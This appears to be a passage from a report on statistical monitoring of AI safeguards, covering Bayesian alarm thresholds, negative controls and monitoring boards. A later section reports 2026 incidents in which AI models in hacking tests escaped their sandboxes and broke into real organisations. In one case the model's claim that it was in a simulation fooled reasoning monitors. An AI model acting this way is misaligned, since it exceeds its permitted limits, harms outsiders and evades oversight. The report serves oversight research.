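The rules in the previous section limit how often a harmless safeguard sets off an alarm. A Bayesian rule instead tracks the probability that the safeguard does harm, given all the data so far. The developer chooses a prior for the rate ratio and an alarm threshold, often 95%. Each time they check the data, they update the prior with the latest counts and raise the alarm if the posterior probability that the rate ratio is above 1 passes the threshold.

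### Two looks at the distress safeguard

When bad outcomes follow the Poisson distribution, a gamma distribution makes a convenient prior because the update needs only addition. If the prior for the rate ratio is Gamma($a$, $b$), then after $n$ events against $E$ expected events the posterior is

$$\text{Gamma}(a + n,\; b + E)$$

and its mean is $(a+n)/(b+E)$. The prior therefore works like earlier data in which the developer saw $a$ bad outcomes against $b$ expected.

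Suppose the developer chooses a Gamma(5, 8) prior. Its mean is 0.63, so they expect the safeguard to prevent over a third of the bad outcomes, but they assign a 10% probability to harm. Suppose also that they check the counts on days 3 and 7, and that each count equals its true average.

| Look | Events seen / expected | Mean rate ratio | Probability of any harm | Probability that the rate ratio exceeds 1.5 |
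|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | none | 0.63 | 10% | 0.8% |
| Day 3 | 12 / 6 | 1.21 | 76% | 16% |
| Day 7 | 28 / 14 | 1.50 | 98% | 48% |

The alarm goes off at the second look; with daily looks, it would have gone off on about day 6. The developer also gets the probability that the harm is large enough to matter, which a significance test does not provide. But the prior lowers the estimated harm from 2 to 1.5, so the method can correctly detect harm and still underestimate its size.

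### The false-alarm rate hidden in a prior

A 95% posterior threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate only for one particular prior. In the simpler case where the safeguard either doubles the rate or has no effect, a developer who starts from even odds needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to reach a posterior of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. A developer who starts from a 1% prior probability of harm needs $19 \times 99$, or 1,881. By the argument behind Wald's test, the probability that a harmless safeguard ever reaches a likelihood ratio of $L$ is at most $1/L$, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 5.3% for the first developer and 0.05% for the second.

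| Prior probability of a doubling | Likelihood ratio needed for a 95% posterior | Highest possible false-alarm rate | Posterior when the likelihood ratio is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 19 | 1 in 19 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,881 | about 1 in 1,900 | 17% |
| 1 in a million | 19 million | 1 in 19 million | 0.002% |

A developer who is nearly certain that the safeguard is safe, and who waits for a 95% posterior probability of harm, has thus chosen a very strict false-alarm rate, probably without noticing. For comparison, the boundary for harm in MERIT-HF allowed a false alarm in about 1 in 200 trials at the first look. Few reviewers would approve a monitoring plan with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 19 million, but the same plan looks reasonable when the developer describes it as waiting to be 95% sure of harm.

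The gamma prior involves a similar hidden choice. After a week, the developer who uses it needs 26 bad outcomes to reach 95%, compared with 21 under the weekly rule in the first section. This higher threshold lowers the false-alarm rate from 4.8% to 0.3%, but it also lowers the power to detect a doubling from 93% to 67%.

The last column of the table converts in the other direction, from a false-alarm rate to a probability of harm. Someone with a 1% prior who uses a rule with a 5% false-alarm rate will act when they think the probability of harm is only 17%. That may be sensible if the alarm leads to a closer look that takes little effort. A developer whose honest prior is low should lower the threshold to suit the action the alarm triggers, without changing the prior.

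### Whether repeated looks need a correction

Supporters of Bayesian monitoring often say that it needs no correction for repeated looks at the data. In *A Bayesian Approach to Sequential Analysis in Post-licensure Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, Li, Stewart and Rose (2020) argue that the decision depends only on the current posterior, so controlling the overall false-alarm rate is "never a goal" of such a study.

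Checking the data more often does not change what a posterior probability means. Suppose developers release 10,000 safeguards, of which 100 double the rate of harm and the rest have no effect. They give each safeguard a 1% prior probability of being harmful and raise an alarm if that probability reaches 95%, however long it takes. All 100 harmful safeguards eventually trigger an alarm. At most about 5 of the 9,900 harmless ones do, because each has no more than a 1 in 1,881 chance of reaching 95%. About 95% of the alarms are therefore correct, whether the developers check hourly or monthly.

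This depends on the prior being right. If only 10 of the 10,000 safeguards were harmful, there could still be about 5 false alarms, and only about 65% of the alarms would be correct.

The claim fails for false alarms when the prior is a smooth curve that gives no extra probability to "no effect". With a flat prior on the logarithm of the rate ratio, the posterior probability of harm after a week passes 95% at 21 events, the same count as in the weekly rule. Each look at a 95% threshold therefore amounts to another one-sided test at the 5% level. If the developer updates after every event, a single bad outcome in the first 37 minutes triggers an alarm, and there is a 5% chance of this happening even when the safeguard is harmless. Later looks add to that chance, and a false alarm is certain if monitoring never ends.

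A stricter threshold only delays the false alarms. With a threshold of 97.5%, a harmless safeguard would trigger an alarm about 7% of the time within five evenly spaced looks and more than 12% of the time within 20. These figures are roughly half the two-sided rates that Armitage and colleagues calculated. The Gamma(5, 8) prior has the same flaw, although false alarms come later because the prior is optimistic. They still come because enough data will outweigh any smooth prior, and a random count eventually rises any fixed number of standard errors above its average.

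Putting a lump of prior probability on "no effect" solves the problem. If the developer gives probability $p$ to harm, spread over whatever sizes they like, and the rest to a rate ratio of exactly 1, a 95% threshold has a false-alarm rate of at most

$$\frac{p}{19(1-p)}$$

however often they look. With $p$ at 10%, that is 0.6%.

A smooth prior can lead to more false alarms, as simulations by Li and colleagues illustrate. They modelled a vaccine with 50,000 doses given before each of ten looks at the data, and used gamma priors that peaked at a rate ratio of 1. Their rule signalled harm when the 95% credible interval, the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, lay entirely above 1. Across three background rates, the rule falsely signalled harm in 5.5% to 10.7% of runs with harmless vaccines, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for maxSPRT.

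In return, the Bayesian rule missed fewer real harms. At the middle background rate, it missed a 20% rise in 26% to 29% of runs, while maxSPRT missed it in 62%. It was also up to 32% faster. In real data on flu vaccine and fever-related seizures in young children from the 2010–2011 season, it signalled in week 11, with 7 cases against 2.5 expected. MaxSPRT signalled in week 13, after about 34,000 more doses, with 15 cases against 4.1 expected.

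Much of this advantage comes from comparing a loose rule with a strict one. Kulldorff designed maxSPRT for continuous monitoring, so with only ten looks at the data its false-alarm rate was far below the 5% it allows. Li and colleagues also tried a 97.5% interval, which cut false alarms to 3% and missed the 20% rise 39% of the time. That is still better than maxSPRT's 62%, but the false-alarm rate is nearly four times as high. They argue that missing a rare, serious reaction is as bad as a false alarm. That is a good reason to accept more false alarms, but a developer could do so with either maxSPRT or a Bayesian method.

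### Calibration by simulation

A developer who wants both a posterior probability and a known false-alarm rate can *calibrate* the alarm threshold. They simulate thousands of harmless safeguards over the whole monitoring period, using the planned looks and the chosen prior, and record the highest posterior probability of harm that each one reaches. Setting the threshold at the value that only 5% of these maximums exceed gives a 5% false-alarm rate. The developer can then simulate safeguards with harms of various sizes to estimate how often the rule detects each size and how long detection takes.

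In the gamma example, the developer can set the threshold for a single look after a week without simulation. The posterior probability of harm is 71% with 20 events and 78% with 21. A threshold of 75% therefore raises the alarm at 21 or more events, which gives it the same false-alarm rate and power as the weekly rule. The developer keeps the optimistic prior to describe their beliefs, but it no longer delays the alarm.

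Dyck and Sauzet (2024), in *The BPgWSP test*, used simulations to tune a Bayesian test for drug reactions. The test needs no comparison group because it checks whether the risk of an event changes with time since the prescription, assuming that unrelated illnesses occur at a steady rate. Dyck and Sauzet simulated 336 scenarios 100 times each, varying the number of patients, the size and timing of the reaction, and the prior belief about when it would occur. They then chose the test settings that best separated samples with a reaction from those without. This criterion balances false alarms against missed harms but does not fix either rate, so a developer who has promised a particular false-alarm rate would need a different criterion.

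Calibrating the threshold removes some of the flexibility that makes Bayesian monitoring attractive. The threshold is valid only for the simulated schedule, so the developer has to simulate again if monitoring runs longer than planned. The simulations also assume a known baseline rate, so they can't show the extra false alarms that a wrong baseline causes.

### Negative control outcomes

A large set of negative control outcomes, which the safeguard can't plausibly affect, shows how biased a comparison is and how much the bias varies between outcomes.

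Suppose the developer has no holdback and takes the baseline from the previous year. The graders see 28 bad outcomes in a week, against 14 expected. They also record serious outcomes unrelated to distress, such as injuries after bad advice on home wiring, and these average 1.3 times their old rates. Let the logarithm of that ratio vary between outcomes with a standard deviation of 0.25. The corrected estimate for the safeguard is $2/1.3$, or about 1.5. With a flat prior, the probability of harm falls from over 99.9% to 92%. If the count stays at twice the old rate, the probability reaches 95% after four weeks but never rises above 96%, because more data reduce the random error in the count but only a better comparison can reduce the uncertainty about the bias.

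Bu, Schuemie and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Surveillance with Adaptive Bias Correction*, built this correction into a vaccine monitoring system. They belong to OHDSI, a research network that analyses health records in a common format. Their model treats the measured effect on each outcome as a true effect plus a bias:

$$\tilde\beta_i = \beta_i + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(\bar b, \tau^2)$$

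Here $\beta_i$ is the logarithm of the true rate ratio, which is 0 for every negative control, so the controls can be used to estimate the average bias $\bar b$ and its spread $\tau$. The model is *hierarchical* because it jointly estimates the individual biases and the distribution they come from. Each month it re-estimates that distribution from all the data so far, then subtracts the bias from the estimate for the outcome of interest and includes the uncertainty about the bias in the result.

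The researchers used 93 negative controls, including leukaemia, hypothermia and chronic pancreatitis. They looked for conditions about as common and severe as suspected vaccine reactions, and clinical experts reviewed the list. To measure power, they also created artificial harms of a known size by shifting the results for each negative control as if the vaccine had multiplied the risk by 1.5, 2 or 4.

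The researchers replayed past data on flu, shingles and HPV vaccines month by month in six US databases covering more than 360 million patients. One type of comparison used the previous year's rate as the expected rate. The other, the self-controlled case series, compared each patient's risk shortly after vaccination with their risk at other times. The researchers gave MaxSPRT the exact schedule on which data would arrive, an advantage that no real user has.

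Even so, maxSPRT's false-alarm rate was far above the 5% it was set to allow. For the HPV vaccine in the largest database, more than half of the negative controls triggered an alarm when the historical comparison made no adjustment for age and sex. The Bayesian method with a 95% threshold stayed near 5%. In the 2024 journal version of the study, Bu and colleagues summarised the false-alarm rates as about 27% for maxSPRT and 5% for their method.

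To compare speed fairly, the researchers adjusted the Bayesian threshold until both methods gave the same number of false alarms. In almost all designs, the Bayesian method took less time to detect half of the artificial harms, especially the smaller ones. But where maxSPRT had a high false-alarm rate, the Bayesian method was set to the same high rate. A user who insists on a 5% false-alarm rate would have to wait longer for detection than those results suggest.

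Correction also improved the estimates. When there was no effect, the 95% intervals contained the true value 68% of the time on average without correction and 95% with it. The average squared error fell by nearly 80%, but the median squared error fell by only about a third, so much of the gain came from avoiding a few very bad estimates.

The method assumes that the outcome of interest has the same kind of bias as the controls. The artificial harms meet this condition because they are altered copies of the controls, but real harms may not. A distressing news story, for example, could increase self-harm without affecting injuries from home wiring. The theory also doesn't guarantee the 5% false-alarm rate in the long run. Bu and colleagues observed this rate over at most a year of monthly checks, and they leave error control over unlimited periods to future research.

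The correction also cannot make up for a lack of cases. The researchers looked for a known link between the shingles vaccine and Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, in a database with only six relevant cases. They estimated a rate ratio of 2.82, almost identical to the 2.84 from an earlier study with 44 cases. But the 95% interval ran from 0.43 to 19, and neither method raised an alarm.

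Negative controls can also help correct for publicity, which inflates counts of voluntary reports. *Non-parametric Bayesian mixture model to study adverse events of COVID-19 vaccines* (2023) uses as controls 36 kinds of event that vaccines are known not to cause. Without reporting bias, their reporting ratios would centre on 1, but heavy reporting about the new vaccines pushes them higher. The model counts an event as a possible signal only when its ratio exceeds those of all 36 controls, and repeats the comparison across many draws from the posterior. This helps if publicity increases every kind of report, but if a newspaper story described one specific harm, only reports of that harm would rise, and the controls would not reveal the bias.

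### Monitoring while the groups stay masked

In a randomised comparison, people who see early results by group may start to treat or grade the groups differently. A team can reduce this risk by monitoring only the total number of events, combined across all groups. *Bayesian detection of potential safety signal from blinded clinical trial data* (Mukhopadhyay and Waterhouse, 2021) describes a way to estimate the probability of harm from that total.

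The method requires knowing the background rate of events. In one example, earlier trials had 18 events in 4,000 patient-years. The new trial has run for 2,000 patient-years, split equally between drug and placebo, so the team expects 9 events if the drug is harmless. Before the trial, the team gives every possible value of the drug group's share of events the same prior probability, which makes any event equally likely to come from either group.

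| Events in both groups together | Probability that the drug raises the rate | Probability that it raises the rate by more than half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 22% |
| 15 | 93% | 76% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 98% |

An error in the background rate can easily produce a signal. The earlier trials are compatible with a rate a third higher, which would raise the expected number of events to 12 and make 15 hardly surprising. Mukhopadhyay and Waterhouse therefore recalculate the result over a range of plausible background rates, and treat a high probability as a reason to ask a separate committee to look at the groups. In a made-up diabetes trial, they set the threshold for further investigation at 80%. Halfway through, 11 heart problems have occurred, compared with about 7 expected. The probability stays above 75% even at the unfavourable end of the plausible range, and the team refers the case to the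 committee.

The developer of the distress safeguard could do the same with a 50% holdback. They would expect 2 bad outcomes a day in total if the safeguard is harmless, and 3 if it doubles the rate (1 from the holdback and 2 from the rest). If the baseline estimate of 2 a day is correct, reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 takes about 14 days, rather than the 18 days needed to compare the two groups without using the baseline. However, a 50% rise in the background rate would also raise the total to 3, so the developer would have to unmask the groups to find out whether the safeguard was responsible.

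### CENTRY, a latent-state model of AI risk

All the methods so far begin with a count of harmful events. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a Bayesian system that would estimate a deployed AI system's risk from its behaviour, without labels marking which interactions were harmful. They treat risk as a *latent state*, meaning the monitor can't observe it and must infer it. They divide it into risk from the training data, the hardware and the model itself, and add a fourth state for the rapid changes of ordinary interaction.

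The monitor has access only to the AI system's inputs and outputs. It predicts the next interaction and measures surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. It then updates the probabilities of the four states and compares a risk rating for each of the three components with a budget. If a rating is too high, the monitor can intervene, for instance by restricting tools or requiring human approval. The priors come from known properties, such as the source of a dataset or the robustness of a model. Banerjee and Raju compare these priors to film ratings.

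The paper includes theorems on keeping risk within budget, on false alarms and on detection delay, each under stated assumptions. Under one theorem, all three risks will stay within budget over a chosen period with at least a chosen probability, provided that effective interventions exist and the system's estimates of the chance of exceeding a budget are accurate to within a known margin. For a new safeguard, the accuracy of those estimates is the main uncertainty, and Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that deployers would have to establish it with data. They present an illustrative example but do not list a test on a deployed system among their contributions, so there are no error rates to compare with those from vaccine monitoring.

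The design also seems poorly suited to detecting harm from a safeguard. Safeguards are not one of the three components, and the monitor has no access to them, so it would presumably attribute their effects to the model. If the distress safeguard had been running from the start, its abrupt endings would be normal behaviour and cause little surprise. The monitor would have information about what happens to users after they leave only if someone added it to the training evidence, which can include incident reports and known outcomes. Separating slow changes from fast ones could still be useful, because a gradual worsening is easy to miss amid day-to-day variation.

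### Choosing between the two approaches

Bayesian monitoring can produce the same alarms as the mixture test in the previous section. That test averages the likelihood ratios for rises of 20%, 50% and 100%. If a Bayesian analysis gives those three sizes equal weight and starts from even odds between harm and no effect, its posterior odds equal that average, so with a threshold of 20 both methods raise an alarm at the same point.

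A rule with a guaranteed false-alarm rate is better when the result has to convince people who don't share the developer's prior. The developer has an interest in the safeguard's success, and an outsider can check a false-alarm rate more easily than a belief. A guarantee also helps a company plan its work, because with 50 harmless safeguards and a 5% rate for each, it should expect two or three false alarms. Li and colleagues accept that their method may not suit clinical trials that require a strict limit on false alarms.

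Bayesian methods have an advantage when earlier data are revised. Alpha spending and maxSPRT assume that data from an earlier look will not change (*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*), but late reports break that assumption, as they did in CAST. A Bayesian can recalculate the posterior from the corrected data, although any calibrated false-alarm rate then becomes approximate. Taking more looks than planned also causes problems for maxSPRT. In simulations by Bu and colleagues, its false-alarm rate was 4.6% when users correctly planned for 24 looks, and 6.6% when they planned for 12 and kept going.

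That error is small compared with the effect of biased data, which raised the rate to about 27%. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) combines maxSPRT with a correction based on negative controls, so correcting the bias does not require a Bayesian alarm rule. A developer without a holdback should therefore spend more effort on finding good negative controls than on choosing between Bayesian and frequentist methods.

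For the distress safeguard, a reasonable plan would use a holdback and a prior with 10% on harm, spread over several sizes, and 90% on no effect. The developer would publish the likelihood ratio at each look along with the posterior, so that readers who think harm is more or less likely could apply their own prior. Setting the alarm threshold at a 95% posterior probability of harm would require a likelihood ratio of 171. If that seems too strict for a safeguard already in use, the developer could set the threshold at about 69%, which requires a likelihood ratio of 20 and keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

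## Deciding who reviews an alarm and when to act

When the likelihood ratio reaches 20, the developer has good reason to suspect the distress safeguard, but somebody still has to decide whether to switch it off. In the invented example, that decision takes 30 days, during which the safeguard causes 60 extra bad outcomes. That is more than four times as many as it causes in the week needed to collect enough data to detect the harm.

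Some alarms lead to no action. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026 to suspicious activity, which staff traced to AI agents being tested. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in OpenAI's tests broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

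### Early harm that fades

The best argument for waiting is that early signs of harm can disappear. In ISIS-1, the atenolol trial described earlier, an early excess of deaths was followed by a clear benefit. The excess was only just significant at the 5% level, before adjusting for repeated looks at the data. DeMets and colleagues say that reversals this large are not common.

Harm can also fade without turning into a benefit. The HERS trial gave hormone replacement therapy or a placebo to 2,700 women with a previous heart attack. After one year, the women on hormones had 1.8 times the risk of coronary heart disease. By four years, the relative risk was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.2). The monitoring board had not found the early trend convincing enough to stop the trial.

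The early excess in HERS may have been chance. If it was real, the hormone group must have done better than the placebo group later on, and the final average hides the harm in the first year. The investigators took this possibility seriously, advising women not to start the treatment to prevent further heart disease but suggesting that those already taking it might reasonably continue. A safeguard could have the same pattern if an abrupt ending hurts people the first time and they then get used to it, so the developer should break down the results by how long each user has had the safeguard.

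Trial boards are also cautious because they can rarely undo a mistaken stop. The treatment's reputation may never recover, and researchers may never run another trial. A developer can switch a safeguard back on the next day, so ISIS-1 and HERS are weaker reasons to wait when the treatment is software.

### Acting before the boundary

Observational studies had suggested that beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, protects against lung cancer. The Finnish ATBC trial gave it or a placebo to more than 28,000 male heavy smokers. A slight trend toward harm appeared during the trial, but the board knew it could not be definitive until the final X-rays were complete, so the trial ran to its planned end. By then 474 men on beta-carotene had developed lung cancer, compared with 402 on placebo, but many scientists were not convinced that beta-carotene was harmful.

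A second trial, CARET, tested beta-carotene in smokers and asbestos workers. Its board saw a relative risk of 1.28 for lung cancer and 1.17 for death, each with a p-value of 0.02. These results did not meet the trial's preset stopping criteria, but the board recommended stopping the treatment because the results matched those of ATBC. CARET ended 21 months early.

A rough pooling of the lung cancer figures from both trials gives a relative risk of 1.21. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about once in 1,500 times, compared with about once in 50 for CARET's own result. The CARET board was not searching for an excuse to ignore its boundary, because ATBC was a separate trial of the same substance in similar people. It is still fair to object that a boundary means little if a board can ignore it, since a board that looks for supporting evidence only after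 seeing its own results could easily find some.

A board may also stop a treatment without proof of harm if the data rule out a benefit. CONSENSUS-II tested an injection of the drug enalapril in 6,090 heart attack patients. Six-month mortality was 11.0% on the drug and 10.2% on placebo (p = 0.26), which is weak evidence of harm but enough to rule out a benefit. Doctors did not use the injection routinely, so the board saw no benefit to patients in continuing the trial.

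The distress safeguard reaches this point early. Under the mixture prior from the second section, the developer is nearly sure by day 3 that the safeguard doesn't work as hoped, but far from sure that it does harm.

DeMets and colleagues want stronger evidence when a treatment is already in wide or enthusiastic use, because it then matters more whether the treatment is harmful or merely useless. A developer can withdraw its own safeguard from everyone at once, so it rarely needs the extra evidence to decide. It would need that evidence to persuade other companies that have copied the safeguard, or a legislature that has made it compulsory.

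### A rule based on the costs of both mistakes

The developer can make two mistakes. Leaving a harmful safeguard on causes 2 extra bad outcomes a day in the example. Switching off one that works, and halves the rate, causes 1. A pause also has other costs, such as staff time and confusion among users, and the developer has to express these in the same unit. Suppose it decides that a pause would be worth the trouble if it prevented three bad outcomes. It should then pause when

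$$p_{\text{harm}} \times h \times D \;>\; p_{\text{benefit}} \times b \times D + F$$

where $h$ is the number of extra bad outcomes a day if the safeguard does harm, $b$ is the number it prevents a day if it works, $D$ is the length of the pause in days, and $F$ is the other costs. Here $h$ is 2, $b$ is 1 and $F$ is 3. The table uses the mixture prior again, with counts at their true average, for a pause of ten days while staff investigate.

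| Day | Chance it doubles the rate | Chance it halves the rate | Expected bad outcomes a pause prevents | Expected cost of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 0.2 | 12 |
| 1 | 8% | 58% | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 29% | 16% | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 52% | 2% | 10.4 | 3.2 |

The developer should pause on day 2, when it still thinks "no effect" is the most likely explanation. If it waited until it was 95% sure of a doubling, it would pause on day 7, after ten more bad outcomes. A high threshold makes sense for announcing that a safeguard is harmful or removing it permanently, but it is far too strict for a pause.

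The rule causes some unnecessary pauses. On day 2 it triggers a pause if there have been at least eight bad outcomes, which would happen about one time in 20 with a safeguard that has no effect. Checking every day adds more false alarms. A safeguard that halves the rate of bad outcomes would reach eight by day 2 only about one time in 900, so most unnecessary pauses would affect safeguards that weren't helping.

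The answer depends on $D$, the period the developer considers. If the safeguard raises the rate by 20%, it causes only 4 extra bad outcomes in ten days, and the developer would have to be more than 75% sure before a pause was worthwhile. If nobody would otherwise reconsider the safeguard for a year, it causes 146 extra bad outcomes. The developer should therefore set $D$ to the time the safeguard would realistically keep running.

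A complete pause also ends the comparison, because no one is using the safeguard any more. Switching it off for a random half of users would halve the harm and allow data collection to continue. A better option in this case is to keep showing the helpline number but stop ending conversations. If showing the number alone prevents a fifth of the bad outcomes, as assumed earlier, there would be 1.6 a day, fewer than with the full safeguard or with none.

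### Safety tests that harmed outsiders

Safety tests are safeguards too, and their designers expect them to be harmless because the model is meant to work in a closed environment against invented targets. But in 2026, models in hacking tests at several companies reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organisations.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
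| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July, after earlier warning signs | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Google, three incidents | May | Late July | 18 September |

The longest part of Anthropic's delay was the time before anyone searched. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs, though the evidence had been available since April. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing, so it could not have relied on complaints.

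Spot checks would probably have failed as well, because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of about 55,000. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic had spent months improving security elsewhere, but says this work did not cover the tests, especially those run by outside partners.

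The first search also missed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because the AI agent Anthropic used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Staff came across that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

OpenAI's delay was different because its staff had seen warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unintended internet access to 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. The alert of 27 June followed. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after an outage, made repairs and resumed the tests, but the people leading that response did not know how significant the earlier observations were. Hugging Face announced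 the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and connected the two events the next day. The longest part of this delay was the nearly eight weeks between the first observation and an effective response. As with the sleep studies, different people held pieces of the evidence and nobody had combined them.

Google learned of its incidents from Irregular, the company that ran the tests. Irregular had also run the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the companies involved in late July, and that Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Discovery probably took the longest, about two to three months, and public confirmation took about seven more weeks. According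 to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026), Google told the three affected organisations but saw no need to inform the public because the models had not damaged those organisations.

That reasoning leaves out the value of a disclosure to other companies. OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic reason to think a similar harm was much more likely and prompted a search, just as the ATBC results did for the CARET board. Irregular also contacted Google after learning of the Hugging Face case. Without OpenAI's disclosure, several of these incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. US Rep. Casar's office went further, writing in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

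Both companies have since tested whether better monitoring would have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors in its investigation. Anthropic says its new live monitors catch the behaviour reliably. However, monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitor also treated this as true.

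Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, partly because the models had written that their targets were simulated. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that their conduct was reckless. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. The company deserves credit for publishing the correction, but it had reached the more comfortable conclusion in its first review, which took a week.

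### What a monitoring board does

In clinical trials, a monitoring board reviews such evidence. Its members are usually the only people who see outcomes by treatment group while the trial is running. They may talk to the sponsor and the investigators in an open session, but they examine the results in private. They then recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

DeMets and colleagues advise that members should not represent the sponsor or the investigators, hold investments in the sponsor, or receive more than normal consulting fees. The sponsor wants the treatment to succeed, and the investigators often believe that it will.

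A board that reviews alarms needs enough time and staff as well as independence. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments (the tasks a model practises on). Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in use for longer. The company was producing environments faster than it could check them, so overwork may explain these mistakes better than loyalty does.

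Boards also oversee measures that seem harmless. Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues, in *Monitoring for Serious Adverse Events*, say that investigators should plan how to detect unintended consequences even when they presume a measure is helpful. Their example is the LIRE trial, which added a note to patients' spine scan reports on how common various findings are. The investigators realised that this reassurance might lead doctors to miss rare but dangerous causes of back pain, so they had external safety officers track emergency visits within 90 days of the scan and deaths within six months. The distress safeguard is similar because it is also a short text, and any harm would come from what people do, or fail to do, after reading it.

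### A board for an AI developer

A board for the distress safeguard would need counts of serious outcomes with and without the safeguard, including late reports, some authority to act, and a plan that the developer had written before release. The developer must keep a holdback to provide the counts without the safeguard.

Boards in medicine normally only make recommendations, as in CAST, where the trial's steering committee accepted the board's advice. An AI board should probably have more power, at least to order a short pause. A mistaken pause is easy to reverse, and a company that is free to ignore a recommendation may spend weeks discussing it. The company could keep the final decision on permanent removal, but it would have to publish its reasons if it restarted the safeguard against the board's advice.

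The written plan should fix the following:

- the outcomes and subgroups the board will see, and how often
- the thresholds for a closer look, a pause and permanent removal
- the costs used in the pausing rule, and the weight given to earlier evidence
- the part of the safeguard to switch off first
- the person who carries out a pause, the deadline for doing so, and who can approve a restart

DeMets and colleagues recommend this kind of document for trials but regard statistical boundaries as guidelines, and the CARET decision shows why. The plan should let the board act before a threshold is crossed, or let the safeguard continue after one is crossed, provided the board explains its reasons equally clearly in both cases.

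OpenAI has adopted part of such a plan since the Hugging Face break-in. It is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the test kept running after staff had assessed the alert. Pausing when uncertain is the right default if an unnecessary pause does little harm. However, the rule covers dangerous actions by models, so a slow rise in harm among users would not set off such an alert.

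### Outside evaluators in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. Anthropic says evaluators need independence and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

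Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report, belongs to a lower tier of evaluators who need approval to publish.

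This is much better than testing a finished model from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is working to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the dates support it.

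The arrangement still differs from a monitoring board in ways that matter for a safeguard. METR cannot see customer data, so its staff could not compare outcomes for users with and without the distress safeguard unless Anthropic gave them the counts. The terms Reuters describes cover access and publication but include no power to pause anything. Developers also choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions.

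OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a different promise, the White House Accord, in which companies agreed to work with external auditors or evaluators. By late November, Anthropic had gone further on access, and neither company had announced anything like a board to monitor how its safeguards affect users.

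### Legal duties

A legal duty to report incidents can shorten only the delay after discovery. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents six days after finding them, so a reporting deadline could have shortened the total delay of more than three months by less than a week. A deadline might have made more difference at Google, where about seven weeks passed between Irregular's warning and public confirmation.

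Such duties may also have gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of that break-in, a research model that OpenAI used internally and did not intend to release. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident, and other states have asked the company to preserve documents. Such investigations can establish what went wrong, but they begin only after someone notices the harm.

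A duty to monitor products after release would cover the earlier part of the delay, but only if it specified the right outcomes. A company could satisfy a general duty by tracking a surrogate measure, such as how often users are shown a helpline. To reveal harm from a safeguard, the duty would have to require companies to compare what happens to people with and without that safeguard.

A law can prevent that comparison. Under the California rule on companion chatbots mentioned in the first section, a developer can't lawfully withhold referrals from a holdback group of suicidal users. The developer could still test different ways of making the referral, including whether to end the conversation afterwards. Learning whether the referral itself helps would require a research exemption or data from places without the requirement.
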